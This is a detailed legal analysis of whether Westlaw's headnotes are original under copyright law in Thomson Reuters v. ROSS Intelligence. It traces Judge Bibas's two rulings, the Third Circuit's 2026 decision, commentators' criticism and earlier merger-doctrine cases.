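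A headnote that copies a sentence exactly from the opinion has the weakest claim to originality. The editor wrote none of it, so it fails both of O'Connor's requirements in Feist, independent creation and creativity. The editor only chose which sentence to copy. Law360 quotes ROSS's objection that, on the trial judge's reasoning, a sentence nobody can own inside an opinion becomes copyrightable once someone isolates it. The objection is strong, since the judge who wrote the opinion is still the sentence's author.

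Small corrections add little originality to a text. Jacobs cited a 1967 case about a publisher that made around forty thousand changes to an earlier edition of a book, almost all of them to punctuation, spelling and typographical errors. The trial court found no originality in them. An editor who deletes a citation and replaces "appellant" with "the tenant" is doing the same sort of work, even though the sentence is better for readers.

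Very short headnotes might be unprotected in the Third Circuit for another reason. Eight of the thirteen judges in *Southco* also held that the part numbers were like titles and short phrases, which the Copyright Office does not register. Becker complained that the majority had given no way to tell a short phrase from a longer, protectable text. Most headnotes are full sentences and probably would not count as short phrases, but one of six or seven words might.

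Headnotes that shorten a judge's sentence but keep most of its words are harder to classify. Careful judges could disagree about Judge Bibas's imitation headnote, for example, which cut a sentence from 37 words to 18. O'Connor required only slight creativity, and deciding what to leave out might be enough. Jacobs would have asked whether the cuts were obvious, and most editors would cut an aside first.

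The argument for creativity is strongest when the editor had to compose the headnote. Suppose the judge in the icy-steps case wrote only, "For the reasons given above, she cannot recover from him, because he had no notice of it." That sentence would be useless to someone without the opinion. The editor has to work out from earlier pages who "she" and "he" are and what "it" was, decide how general the rule should be, and write something like, "A landlord who does not know that common steps are icy is not liable to a tenant who falls on them."

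Jacobs's opinion somewhat supports protecting this kind of work. He approved an earlier decision that found a revised medical text original partly because its author had selected, condensed and described additional source material. The author had also added new sections and illustrations, so the decision does not establish that condensing alone is enough for originality. But the editor in the icy-steps case has chosen both the facts and nearly all the words, and another editor following the same manual could describe the holding just as accurately in a noticeably different sentence.

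## The trial judge's two rulings, in 2023 and 2025

Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled twice on whether Westlaw's headnotes are original, and his rulings conflict. In September 2023 he wrote that a headnote that merely copies an opinion cannot be protected by copyright, and he left a jury to decide how far West's headnotes went beyond copying. In February 2025 he held that all of them are original, including any that repeat a judge's words exactly.

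### The 2023 ruling: overlap with the opinion

Thomson Reuters had registered Westlaw's content as a single compilation. ROSS argued that taking a few thousand headnotes from a collection of hundreds of thousands could not infringe the copyright in that compilation. Bibas disagreed, because copyright in a compilation extends to any part that could have copyright by itself. He saw headnotes as short written works by Thomson Reuters, so each could have its own copyright. He therefore had to consider the headnotes one at a time.

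Bibas thought that whether each headnote was protected depended on how much it overlapped with the judicial opinion it came from. A headnote that only copied the opinion had no protection. If it differed by more than a "trivial" amount, Thomson Reuters had a valid copyright, and less overlap made that copyright stronger.

The parties disagreed about how much the headnotes overlapped with the opinions. Thomson Reuters offered evidence that its editors wrote their own accounts of the important facts, issues and holdings. ROSS offered evidence that West's protocols required headnotes to "follow or closely mirror the language of judicial opinions." A judge may not choose between conflicting evidence at summary judgment, so Bibas left originality to a jury.

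The overlap also affected whether ROSS had taken anything that belonged to West. A memo question and a headnote might look alike because LegalEase copied the headnote, or because both followed the same sentence in the opinion, which anyone may copy. LegalEase had admitted to copying parts of some headnotes, so Bibas ruled that some copying had taken place. He left the jury to decide whether the copied material was West's own expression.

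Even in 2023, the judge doubted that headnotes were very creative. In discussing fair use, he wrote that editors may make creative choices about which points to summarize and how, but that those choices are "constrained." He compared headnotes to news reports, in which copyright can protect the wording but not the facts. He did not discuss merger.

### The 2025 ruling: the editor as sculptor

The trial was due to begin on August 26, 2024. Four days earlier, Bibas postponed it without either side asking, according to ROSS Intelligence's *Petition for Certification Under 28 U.S.C. § 1292(b)*. He had studied the case materials again and decided that his 2023 ruling "had not gone far enough," so he invited new briefs and heard argument in December. Bibas began his new opinion, dated February 11, 2025, by writing that a wise man "knows when he is wrong."

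He now put more weight on *Feist*'s "extremely low" threshold. He wrote that an editor can meet it by "distilling, synthesizing, or explaining" part of an opinion. Those words cover an editor who shortens a passage, joins several statements or supplies missing context, but not obviously one who copies a sentence unchanged.

Bibas's two further arguments also cover sentences that West copied unchanged from opinions. He held that the headnotes together are an original compilation because West selects and arranges them. He also held that each headnote is original by itself, which he said became clear when he compared the editor to a sculptor. Copyright protects a sculpture, though not the raw block of marble, because the artist chooses what to cut away and what to leave. He reasoned that a headnote copied word for word is likewise "a carefully chosen fraction of the whole," and that the editor's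 choice expresses a view about which point of law matters.

This new view also explains why Bibas no longer needed a jury to decide originality. A factual dispute prevents summary judgment only if resolving it could change the result. In 2023, the parties' dispute over how closely Westlaw's editors followed judicial opinions could have changed it. Neither side had conceded the point by 2025, but it no longer affected originality because Bibas had decided that a headnote could be original even if it completely overlapped with the opinion. He later acknowledged that he had considered the same precedents both times.

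The last step of the sculptor comparison has a weakness, because copyright protects expression rather than ideas, and Bibas found the creativity of a verbatim headnote in "the editor's idea" of what is important. Sculptors given similar blocks of marble would almost certainly carve different statues, but editors who choose the same sentence will produce identical headnotes.

Bibas compared editors to sculptors because both create something by removal, but he did not claim that they are equally creative. Later in the same opinion, when he weighed fair use, he wrote that the material was "not that creative" and that an editor is less creative than an artist or novelist starting from scratch.

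He also held that the Key Number System was original, because there are many logical ways to organize legal topics and Thomson Reuters had chosen one. But the parties still disputed whether and how ROSS had used the system, so he left that claim for trial.

### Comparing three texts

Bibas held that verbatim headnotes are original, but his test for copying led him not to grant Thomson Reuters judgment on any of them. For each memo question, he asked whether it more closely resembled the headnote or the opinion.

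He demonstrated the comparison with his imitation headnote from *Feist* and a memo question to match it:

| Part of the sentence | Case opinion | Headnote | Memo question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | "Original, as the term is used in copyright, means only" | "Originality, for copyright purposes, means" | "Does originality for copyright purposes mean" |
| Independent creation | Says that the author created the work independently, with an aside about copied works | Keeps "independently created" but drops the author and the aside | Same as the headnote |
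| Creativity | "possesses at least some minimal degree" | "has some minimal degree" | Same as the headnote |

The opinion column shows what anyone was free to copy. Comparing it with the headnote shows what the editor changed, and the question column shows that those changes reappear in the memo. Someone working only from *Feist* might well have asked about originality, but would be unlikely to write "for copyright purposes," drop the same aside and change "possesses" to "has."

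A judge can learn very little from this comparison when the headnote copies the opinion verbatim. A question that matches the headnote also matches the opinion, so a lawyer could have taken it from either.

Matching changes are evidence of copying whether or not they are creative. Changing "possesses" to "has" helps show where a question came from, but is hardly creative. Rural Telephone lost to Feist even though its fictitious listings helped show that Feist had used its directory.

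### From 21,787 headnotes to 2,243

Thomson Reuters accused ROSS of infringing 21,787 headnotes and asked for summary judgment on two batches, one of 5,367 and one of 2,830. Bibas had ordered ROSS to list the headnotes that quoted opinions verbatim or nearly verbatim, and the larger batch consisted of headnotes that ROSS had left off that list. Thomson Reuters argued that by omitting them, ROSS had admitted that copyright protected them. Bibas replied that the omission might indicate how similar the headnotes were to the opinions, but it did not show that the memo questions had copied the headnotes, so he left the whole batch for trial.

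The figure of 2,830 came from the work of ROSS's own expert, Barbara Frederiksen-Cross. She matched each of the more than 25,000 memo questions with the most similar headnote, and each headnote with the most similar passage in the opinion. She then rated the similarity of each pair from one to five. In 2,830 cases, she rated the question as a close match to the headnote but did not rate the headnote as a verbatim or near-verbatim copy of the opinion. She counted only headnotes whose copyright had not expired.

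Thomson Reuters called these ratings an admission that ROSS had infringed. ROSS disagreed, and in 2023 Bibas had dealt with the batch in three groups:

| Headnotes | ROSS's response | Ruling in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,623 | Thomson Reuters had not included them in its list of copied headnotes | Excluded from summary judgment |
| 1,019 | The opinion was identical to the headnote, or closer to the question than the headnote was | Left to the jury |
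| 188 | No specific objection | Similar enough to the questions, but the jury had to decide whether copyright protected them |

In 2025 Bibas brought the 1,623 headnotes back into consideration. Thomson Reuters had filed its list on the same day that ROSS filed the expert's report, so it had not had a chance to use her findings. Bibas treated the report as a concession that LegalEase had copied all 2,830 headnotes, but "to make sure," he also compared the questions, headnotes and opinions one by one. He looked at 3,384 headnotes because the parties disagreed about whether valid copyright registrations still covered another 554.

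Thomson Reuters had to prove that LegalEase had actually copied a headnote and that the resulting question was substantially similar to it. Courts judge similarity from the viewpoint of an ordinary user, and Bibas considered himself one because he reads Westlaw headnotes as a lawyer and judge. ROSS wanted him to require virtually identical wording, as the Ninth Circuit does for thin copyrights. Bibas required a closer match where a headnote had less protectable expression, but he did not formally adopt the Ninth Circuit's test.

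Bibas found infringement of 2,243 headnotes, about a tenth of those Thomson Reuters had accused ROSS of copying. He chose only headnotes whose language "very closely tracks" the memo question "but not the language of the case opinion," and only where he thought no reasonable jury could disagree. He left the rest for trial. For the 2,243, a jury still had to decide whether some of the copyrights had expired or Thomson Reuters had registered them too late.

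This method selected headnotes that differed from their opinions. The expert had already screened out the near-verbatim ones, and Bibas then kept those whose differences reappeared in the memo questions. The 2,243 headnotes are therefore weak evidence of how closely West's headnotes follow opinions in general. Thomson Reuters could probably have won on most or all of them under the 2023 standard, without Bibas's sculptor analogy, because a headnote that does not track its opinion is likely to differ by more than a trivial amount.

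His public opinion is less clear about how creative the differences were. To find substantial similarity, he had to identify which parts of each headnote were original expression, but he described only comparing the wording. He listed the 2,243 headnotes in a sealed appendix and did not publish his comparisons.

Montgomery-Reeves describes the 2,243 headnotes as coming from the batch of 2,830. That batch includes 1,019 on which ROSS had offered contrary evidence in 2023, and the other two groups contain only 1,811. If that description is right, at least 432 of the 2,243 must be among the 1,019. Bibas evidently found ROSS's evidence on those headnotes too weak to justify a trial, but outsiders can't compare the texts to see why.

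### Merger and the early criticism

After finding the headnotes original, Bibas rejected merger in one sentence, writing that "there are many ways to express points of law from judicial opinions." He gave no example and did not ask how many ways there were to state the point in any particular headnote. He also rejected a related defense called scenes à faire, which leaves stock elements, such as the damsel in distress in a historical romance, free to copy. He wrote that nothing about a judicial opinion requires anyone to cut it down to West's headnotes.

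Some of the first commentators focused mainly on fair use. Matthew Sag's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, written within hours of the ruling, hardly discussed originality. Others thought Bibas had gone wrong before he reached fair use.

Thomson Reuters publishes William Patry's copyright treatises, but in *Westlaw and AI* (2025) he objected to the sculptor comparison. He wrote that the words of the opinion existed before the editor started removing any, whereas Michelangelo's *David* was not already inside the marble. "What matters is what you add," he wrote. He had no doubt that a compilation of headnotes could be original, but he questioned whether individual headnotes were.

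Patry's argument is much stronger against verbatim headnotes than against those an editor has reworded. He recognized that Bibas had not granted judgment on verbatim headnotes, and he called the infringement ruling "exceedingly narrow."

In *Some Comments on Today’s Thomson Reuters v. Ross Copyright Ruling*, the law professor Eric Goldman found the comparison "wholly unpersuasive" for another reason. He wrote that sculptors have great freedom, while people who summarize court opinions must be faithful to them. Headnotes are often only a sentence or two long. He thought editors could vary a headnote only slightly without making it less accurate, so either the headnote was not original or merger should limit its protection.

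Goldman's point about editors' freedom does not show that headnotes lack originality, because *Feist* requires only a little creativity, which an editor with few choices may still exercise. The point is stronger as an argument about merger, which depends on how many usable wordings remain. Goldman complained that Bibas had rejected the merger defense too quickly and that the sealed appendix prevented anyone from checking the findings of similarity.

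The Authors Alliance's *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025), published two days after the ruling, made both objections. Judging from the unredacted evidence, the group found it nearly impossible to see creativity in any individual headnote. It also argued that Bibas had misunderstood merger by counting every possible wording instead of only the reasonable and natural ones.

Several legal technology companies and a nonprofit later extended the sculptor comparison in a brief supporting ROSS. Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms (2025) argued that the judge is the sculptor and the opinion is the finished statue, so a headnote editor is like an artist who reproduces parts of a public-domain statue as faithfully as possible. This comparison fits a verbatim headnote better than one that treats the opinion as raw marble. The group also claimed that anyone with the right training would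 recognize which parts were worth reproducing, but lawyers often disagree about what a court has decided.

### Two questions for the Third Circuit

A little over a month after the ruling, ROSS asked Bibas for permission to appeal before trial. He granted it in an order dated April 3, 2025, and postponed the trial planned for May. He put two questions to the Third Circuit: whether the headnotes and the Key Number System were original, and whether ROSS's use of the headnotes was fair.

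Bibas explained his decision on May 23. He wrote that he was still confident in his February ruling, but that "the questions here are hard." A trial would be expensive, ROSS was already short of money, and a mistake on either question could make the trial pointless. He gave ROSS "a reasonable chance" of winning on appeal.

Such an appeal has to raise a question of law. Bibas acknowledged that originality can depend heavily on facts, so he defined the legal issue as how much "creative spark" copyright requires. ROSS Intelligence argued in its petition that originality was a pure question of law, and cited his two conflicting opinions as evidence that the answer was open to doubt. It also called his reasoning about verbatim headnotes a legal error.

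In May, Bibas defended the originality of the headnotes without the comparison to sculpture. He thought the compilation was easily original, since editors choose which parts of an opinion matter most. ROSS had relied on *Matthew Bender*, but Bibas pointed out that the Second Circuit had expressly left headnotes out of that case. He called individual headnotes the "closer call." To write one, he said, an editor has to separate the court's holding from its dicta (remarks not necessary to the decision) and decide which holdings are most important, and lawyers and judges may argue fiercely about both.

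This argument is better than the sculptor comparison because it identifies a judgment that editors really make and that competent editors may make differently. But it gives little support for protecting verbatim headnotes, and it is weak when the judge has written "we hold that" and nobody disputes what follows.

Neither certified question mentioned merger. Montgomery-Reeves explained that an appeals court is generally limited to the certified questions in this kind of appeal, but may consider any grounds for reversing the decision. The first question included the Key Number System, but ROSS never challenged the system's originality in its appeal briefs, so the Third Circuit considered only the headnotes.

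## The Third Circuit's reasoning on originality

The Third Circuit agreed with Judge Bibas that the 2,243 headnotes are original, but apparently did not adopt his most disputed claim, that even a headnote copied word for word from an opinion is original. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary published a week after the ruling, reports that the court expressly left that question open because none of the 2,243 was a verbatim copy. The narrower ruling is easier to defend than Bibas's. It also makes the wording of the headnotes more important, because a court that has not decided whether verbatim copies are original cannot treat the overlap between headnote and opinion as irrelevant.

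### How the court found a "creative spark"

An appeals court reviews a summary judgment afresh, without deferring to the trial judge. It asks whether a reasonable jury could have found for the losing side, and it may affirm for different reasons. The three judges therefore did not have to choose between Bibas's 2023 and 2025 opinions or accept the comparison of an editor to a sculptor.

Judge Montgomery-Reeves asked whether Thomson Reuters' materials were "sufficiently original for copyright protection" and concluded that the "undisputed evidence" showed a creative spark in them. The idea comes from *Feist*, where Justice O'Connor wrote that most works have such a spark, "no matter how crude, humble or obvious" it might be. Under that standard, Thomson Reuters had to show only that its editors made some real choice, however modest, in writing the headnotes.

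ROSS wanted the court to ask a different question, which Patently-O's *Headnote Wars in the AI Space* (2025) describes as whether anyone can own copyright in a short quote or paraphrase of a judicial holding. That question focuses on the judge, who made the holding and usually supplied many of the words, while Montgomery-Reeves's focuses on the editor. ROSS has since complained to the full court that the panel asked the wrong question, but on originality the panel's question is closer to *Feist*, which requires a judge to look at what the person claiming copyright contributed. ROSS's question also groups quotes with paraphrases, although the case for protecting a paraphrase is much stronger.

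Montgomery-Reeves quotes a definition from West's instructions to its editors, which were part of the undisputed evidence. Under that definition, a headnote may either state a rule in general terms or give the result the rule requires on the particular facts. An editor can therefore write about the same passage in two different ways. In the icy-steps case, one accurate headnote might cover landlords and unknown dangers in general, while another might cover only this landlord and the ice.

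According to Brinsa, the court distinguished headnotes from opinions on the grounds that editors decide which legal points are important and how to word them. The choice of points mainly supports the originality of the whole set of headnotes on an opinion, while the choice of wording makes an individual headnote the editor's own writing.

The court's caution about verbatim headnotes suggests that it saw this difference. An editor who copies a sentence unchanged has still decided that its point matters. If that decision were enough for originality, verbatim headnotes would be original too, and the court would have had little reason to leave the question open. However, judges also sometimes avoid questions because a case does not require an answer.

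West's instructions are useful evidence, but they cannot prove that a particular headnote is original. They show that editors had room to make choices, but only the headnotes themselves can show that editors used it. This matters in the Third Circuit because, under the reasoning in *Southco*, only the choices left to the editor count, not the thought that went into the instructions.

Thomson Reuters emphasized in its brief that the Supreme Court had repeatedly recognized headnotes as copyrightable, according to the law firm Stevens & Lee in *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*. *Callaghan* supports the ruling by establishing that someone other than the judge can own a headnote. But the Court did not test any headnote for creativity in that case, so the finding of a creative spark has to rest on *Feist* and the evidence about West's editors.

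### Why the court did not need a jury

Judges can decide originality without a trial, as the Supreme Court did in *Feist* and the Third Circuit did in *Southco*. In both cases, the company claiming copyright lost. A defendant can win summary judgment by showing that the owner has no evidence of creativity. Thomson Reuters had to do more, because a plaintiff must prove that it owns a valid copyright. It could win without a trial only if its evidence was so one-sided that every reasonable jury would find the headnotes original.

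Copyright requires only a little creativity, so almost any jury would find that a headnote plainly composed by an editor has enough. If the law required a high degree of creativity, reasonable people would often disagree about whether a headnote met the standard.

In 2023 Bibas thought a jury was necessary because the parties disagreed about how closely headnotes follow opinions. Two years later he decided that the disagreement did not matter, since even a verbatim headnote was original. The Third Circuit could not rely on that explanation while leaving open whether verbatim headnotes are original. A better explanation for why no jury was needed is that the parties disagreed about West's headnotes in general, and Bibas had since narrowed the case to 2,243 of them. Nobody can seriously dispute the wording of those headnotes, and a judge can compare each one with its opinion.

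In a footnote, Montgomery-Reeves writes that, according to ROSS's expert, the memo questions for the batch of 2,830 headnotes differed "significantly" from the opinions. She says Bibas concluded that for 2,243 of the headnotes "no reasonable juror could conclude these headnotes were not copied."

This footnote supports a finding of copying more strongly than one of originality. It explains why LegalEase must have taken its questions from the headnotes rather than the opinions, but a jury that fully accepted this would still have to decide whether an editor's changes amounted to authorship.

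"Significantly" may also be too strong. The expert had screened out only verbatim and near-verbatim headnotes, and a headnote that is not quite near-verbatim can still take most of its words from the judicial opinion. The statement that none of the 2,243 headnotes is verbatim also depends partly on whether Bibas was right to reject ROSS's contrary evidence on some of them.

The court's conclusion is probably right for most of the 2,243 headnotes, since *Feist* requires so little originality, but it is less certain for all of them. Judge Bibas selected them by their wording, and some may differ from the opinions they summarize only in ways that any careful editor would have chosen. His list is sealed, so outsiders cannot check how many do.

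### The instruction to follow the court's language

At the hearing in June 2026, ROSS's lawyer, Mark Davies, relied heavily on West's instruction that editors track the judge's language. Ritti and Whitford, who covered the hearing for the news service MLex, report that he called the editors' departures from that language too "trivial" to count as original.

The judges answered with examples. Judge Montgomery-Reeves cited headnotes in which editors had condensed long passages into short statements of principle, and asked why that work was not "sufficiently original." Judge Bove discussed a headnote on a 1953 decision of the Virginia Supreme Court, *Seymour & Burford Buick Corp. v. Richardson*. He observed that the editor had left out citations and other parts of the opinion and had independently chosen what to highlight. "I think everybody agrees this is not some remarkable level of creativity,"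 he said, "but there are things going on here that go beyond copying."

Montgomery-Reeves's example of reducing three paragraphs to a sentence is the better one. The writer has to decide what the paragraphs have in common, which qualifications to keep and how to connect them, and the result is a sentence the judge did not write. Leaving out a citation takes much less thought, because almost everyone who shortens legal writing cuts the citations first. The other omissions in the Virginia headnote may have been harder to decide on, and if so, they would be better evidence of authorship.

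The copyright statute also gives some support to the judges' view. Its definition of a derivative work, meaning one based on an earlier work, includes an "abridgment" and a "condensation." It also covers editorial revisions and annotations that "as a whole" represent original authorship. Congress evidently thought that someone could be an author by shortening or explaining another person's writing. The definition is therefore hard to reconcile with the idea that following an existing text closely rules out originality. But it does not make every abridgment original, and copyright in a derivative work covers only what its author added.

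ROSS's argument about the manual is also weakest for the 2,243 headnotes on appeal. A general instruction to follow the court's words would be important evidence if nobody knew what the editors had written. But Bibas had the texts, and he chose headnotes whose language did not follow the opinion's. Even if the editors had the same instruction for every headnote, they departed from the court's wording in these.

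ROSS could reply that the editors changed the judge's wording only because they had to. West allows changes for clarity, and some of these leave an editor with nothing to decide. If a judge writes "he had no notice of it," an editor who replaces "he" with "the landlord" and "it" with "the ice" is filling in the obvious words. The reply would succeed against a headnote with no other changes, but it fails against one that combines several passages, because the editor could write more than one clear sentence and has to choose.

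### Accuracy and creativity

A related objection is that a good headnote has no room for creativity, because the editor's job is to state a point of law as plainly and accurately as possible. On this view, anything the editor contributes takes the headnote further from what the court held.

A headnote can be original even though it must accurately reflect the opinion, because *Feist* requires much less than invention. An editor can still choose among accurate statements. Translations must also be faithful to a text, and the copyright statute lists them with abridgments as derivative works. Two translators can be equally faithful to a paragraph and still write different English.

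Thomson Reuters answered ROSS with its list of the decisions editors make. Briefly's *Thomson Reuters Tells Appeals Court* reports the company's argument that these choices easily met the standard in *Feist*.

Of the choices on that list, only phrasing and the inclusion of facts answer the objection about accuracy. The link and the key number are not part of a headnote's text, and the number of headnotes on an opinion doesn't show how an editor worded any of them. Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*, which reprints a Westlaw news briefing on the case, describes the relevant choices more simply as wording and context.

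Lexis's headnotes were also evidence for Thomson Reuters, because Lexis writes its own and words them differently. If both publishers' headnotes on the same point are accurate, accuracy did not dictate the wording of either. This is some of the best evidence that editors have a choice. However, Lexis's editors may have picked different points from the same opinion, in which case the different wording proves little. They also have a legal reason to avoid West's phrasing and might otherwise write something closer to it. The comparison shows that more than one accurate headnote is possible, but not how many good ones there are, which matters more for merger than for originality.

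The headnotes' accuracy did matter in the fair use analysis. According to Brinsa, the court considered the headnotes largely factual, and the second fair use factor, the nature of the copied work, slightly favored ROSS. Ritti and Whitford report that at the hearing, Davies argued on this factor that headnotes are "not like poetry," and Montgomery-Reeves replied that the bar for originality "doesn't seem very high." The two positions are compatible, because a work can pass the originality test while being less creative than most.

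### Short sentences and a very large database

In framing the issue, ROSS also emphasized that headnotes are short. *Southco* lent this argument some support, because a majority of the full court held, as a separate reason for its decision, that part numbers are like the short phrases that the Copyright Office will not register. If a headnote is too short to be a work, copyright does not protect it, however carefully an editor wrote it.

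The panel seems not to have doubted that a headnote is long enough to be a work. Brinsa reports that when the court considered how much ROSS had taken, it treated each headnote as a complete work. That statement concerned fair use, and it does not explain how to distinguish a short phrase from a work. But if the court considered each headnote a complete work, it could hardly have thought headnotes too short to be works.

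Length is a rough sign of how many choices a writer had. At West's recommended limit of 800 characters, an editor has room for several clauses and can arrange them in many ways. The Nevada headnote on lost property that LegalEase used in its guide has only twelve words. It could be worded differently, for example by saying that a Nevada court may conclude from an owner's conduct that he has given up his property, but an editor has few decisions to make in a sentence that short. If the judge's own sentence was similar, the headnote may contain nothing original. The court's conclusion is much safer for the longer headnotes, but the list of the 2,243 headnotes is sealed, so readers can't tell how many are as short as the Nevada example.

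In the trial court, ROSS objected that Thomson Reuters had registered Westlaw's content as a whole. Bibas answered that the copyright extends to any part that could be copyrighted by itself, but this covers only headnotes that are individually original. Practice Source reports that on appeal, Thomson Reuters pointed out that the Copyright Office had recognized Westlaw's "original selection and arrangement" by registering it. The registration is good evidence that Westlaw as a whole is original, which few people doubt, but it is little evidence that any particular headnote is.

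In his 2025 opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Bibas accepted that registrations from 1981 to 2019 gave Thomson Reuters a valid copyright in the compilation. But he warned that if the company based its case on individual headnotes, it would have to show at trial which ones fell within the period the registrations covered and had not entered the public domain. An original headnote can still fail on either point, so the Third Circuit's ruling on originality does not remove the need for that evidence.

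ROSS made a similar argument about scale on appeal as part of its fair use defense, saying it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. That is about 22,400 headnotes, close to the 21,787 that Thomson Reuters originally accused it of copying. The 2,243 headnotes in the ruling are about 0.008% of the total. Brinsa reports that the court was not persuaded, partly because it regarded each headnote as a separate work.

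Each side would benefit from defining the work one way when the court considers originality and another way when it measures copying. If the work is all of Westlaw, Thomson Reuters can easily prove originality, but ROSS took almost none of it. If the work is a single headnote, ROSS took nearly all of each one it copied, but Thomson Reuters has to show that each was original. The court treated each headnote as a complete work when it measured the copying, which committed it to judging the originality of each headnote individually too. West's skill in choosing 28 million headnotes therefore does not make a headnote original if none of its wording is.

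### Headnotes copied word for word

In a passage that the ABA Journal quotes, Bibas found enough "creative spark" even in headnotes that copied opinions verbatim, so he had no need to separate them from the rest. Montgomery-Reeves also found a creative spark, but in headnotes that differed from their opinions.

If Brinsa's account is right, the court neither approved nor rejected Bibas's view of verbatim headnotes. The three rulings then compare as follows:

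| Type of headnote | Bibas, 2023 | Bibas, 2025 | Third Circuit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied word for word | Not protected | Original | Left open, as Brinsa reports |
| Slightly changed | Protected only if the changes are more than trivial | Original | Not at issue, if ROSS's expert rated the headnotes correctly |
| Condensed or reworded | Protected | Original | Original |

The judgment on appeal concerned only 2,243 of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but a reader of brief accounts of the decision could easily conclude that all of them now have copyright protection. Justia's *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit* (2026), a page of case summaries, says the court held that Thomson Reuters' "editorial headnotes" are original. Montgomery-Reeves's own introduction refers to the company's "materials" without distinguishing one type of headnote from another.

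Thomson Reuters' lawyer, Dale Cendali, had encouraged a narrow ruling. According to Ritti and Whitford, she told the judges that the issue was narrower than Davies suggested, because the headnotes covered by the judgment differed from the opinions they summarized and ROSS's own expert had admitted that they were not verbatim copies. This was a sensible way to defend the judgment, because Cendali could win without answering ROSS's best objection, which was that a sentence nobody can own inside an opinion should not become private property once West prints it separately.

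Bove seemed more willing to go further. He said "there is discretion" even in an example that ROSS called a "straight copy." This resembles Bibas's argument and has the same weakness. A person who chooses a line from an old poem for a greeting card uses discretion but does not become the line's author. The editor of a whole book of such lines may have a copyright in the selection, but it would not stop anyone from reprinting one of them. Questions and remarks at a hearing do not bind a court, and Bove joined an opinion that, according to Brinsa, did not adopt his point.

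If the question comes up again, *Feist* gives the Third Circuit a good reason to reject Bibas's view, because every word of a verbatim headnote originated with a judge.

The more difficult headnotes will be those in which the editor has only cut words from a judge's sentence. Every remaining word is the judge's, but the editor has decided what a reader can do without. An editor who removes a citation and an aside has probably added nothing original. If the cuts reduce a page of qualifications to one clear rule, they may show as much judgment as rewriting would. ROSS's expert put verbatim and near-verbatim headnotes in the same category, which kept many of these headnotes out of the batch that Bibas compared. A court ruling on them could not rely on her ratings and would have to decide how much an editor can contribute by deletion alone.

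## Earlier merger cases: how courts define the idea

To apply merger to an original headnote, a judge has to define the idea and then ask how many ways it can be expressed. The definition often decides the case, because a broad idea can usually be expressed in many ways, while a very narrow idea may have only one expression.

### Forms and contest rules

Some courts trace merger to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Baker v. Selden* (1879). Charles Selden wrote a book about a bookkeeping method that showed a day's, week's or month's business on one page or two facing pages. The book included blank forms with ruled lines and headings. Baker sold account books for much the same method, but he arranged the columns differently and used other headings. The owner of Selden's copyright argued that nobody could use the method without using substantially the same forms.

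Justice Joseph Bradley drew the opposite conclusion from that argument. If people needed such forms to use the method, then the forms were "necessary incidents" to it, and Selden had given them to the public by publishing his book. Only a patent could have given him control of the method, and he did not have one.

Bradley also limited the rule to people who wanted to use the method. Copying Selden's words or illustrations into another book that taught bookkeeping would still infringe. *Baker* is therefore more helpful to people who copy a tool than to people who copy an explanation.

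In *Reconceptualizing Copyright's Merger Doctrine* (2016), the Berkeley law professor Pamela Samuelson considers *Baker* a forerunner of merger, not its source. She read 150 judicial opinions on the doctrine and found that courts had reached similar results for decades before naming it.

The First Circuit decided one of those earlier cases, *Morrissey v. Procter & Gamble Co.*, in 1967. Frank Morrissey owned the copyright in rules for a sweepstakes that used contestants' Social Security numbers. He sent them to Procter & Gamble and offered a license. The company later printed a contest on boxes of Tide detergent, and its first rule was almost identical to his.

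The trial judge had doubted that the rule was original. The First Circuit instead ruled against Morrissey because the subject was so simple that it allowed "at best only a limited number" of wordings. Procter & Gamble's own evidence showed more than one way to word the rule, but the court refused to treat copyright as "a game of chess in which the public can be checkmated." Otherwise, a few people could register a handful of versions and leave nobody else free to use the rule.

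The First Circuit could have given Morrissey a thin copyright, which might have been enough for him to win because the two rules were so similar. Instead, it held that Procter & Gamble was free to use his wording even if the company had copied it deliberately. The choice between merger and thin copyright therefore matters most when a copy is nearly exact.

Samuelson reports that courts have widely followed *Morrissey* and that few now limit merger to ideas with only one possible expression. Courts have generally declined to say how many alternatives are enough to prevent merger. In a 1992 ruling in Apple's lawsuit against Microsoft, a judge thought that letting one author own even one of nine possible forms would do serious harm. Many courts also give less weight to alternatives that are inefficient, impractical or unreasonable.

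### The Third Circuit's test

The Third Circuit set out its own test in *Apple Computer, Inc. v. Franklin Computer Corp.* (1983). Franklin copied Apple's operating system so that its competing computer could run software written for the Apple II. According to Samuelson, Franklin's lawyers introduced the word "merge" to describe their argument that Apple's ideas were inseparable from its code.

The court asked whether programmers could write other programs that performed the same function. If they could, Apple's programs were protected expression. Franklin conceded that it could have rewritten at least some of them, but it wanted a computer that would work with Apple's software. The court dismissed this as "a commercial and competitive objective" that had nothing to do with merger.

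Much depended on that definition of the idea, because there are many ways to write an operating system that performs a given function but probably far fewer to write one that also runs all the software made for the Apple II. Samuelson thinks the court was right to reject Franklin's defense given the evidence it had, but she notes that later defendants have often done better with arguments about compatibility.

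In *Educational Testing Service v. John Katzman* (1986), the Third Circuit applied the test to exam questions. Educational Testing Service (ETS), which produces the SAT college admission test, sued Katzman and his company, Princeton Review, which prepared students for the SAT. ETS said the company's practice tests had copied its questions and forced it to retire at least 289 of them. One practice question repeated an ETS algebra problem but changed the value of *x* from 3 to 4. Princeton Review argued that there were only a limited number of ways to express the ideas in the questions.

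Judge Dolores Sloviter rejected the argument that only a few questions could be written about square roots or dangling participles. ETS could own the questions it wrote to test the rules of punctuation, though not the rules themselves, and others had "ample latitude" to write their own questions. She treated the idea as the knowledge a question tested. If she had instead defined it as one particular algebra problem, a competitor could have changed little except the numbers.

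Sloviter quoted *Apple*'s rule that merger does not apply if other ways of expressing the idea "are not foreclosed as a practical matter." The word "practical" suggests that an alternative must be more than conceivable to defeat merger. But she also wrote that a limited number of alternatives may affect how much others can copy, but does not make an original expression "per se incapable of copyright protection." That is hard to reconcile with *Morrissey*, which denied all protection because the number of possible wordings was limited. She did not have to resolve the conflict because she thought many other questions were obviously possible, and she expressly declined to define the limits of merger.

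The Third Circuit was reviewing a preliminary injunction, so it decided only that ETS was likely to win. The U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Katzman*, notes that a 2006 Supreme Court decision abrogated the ruling "on other grounds," which leaves its discussion of merger intact.

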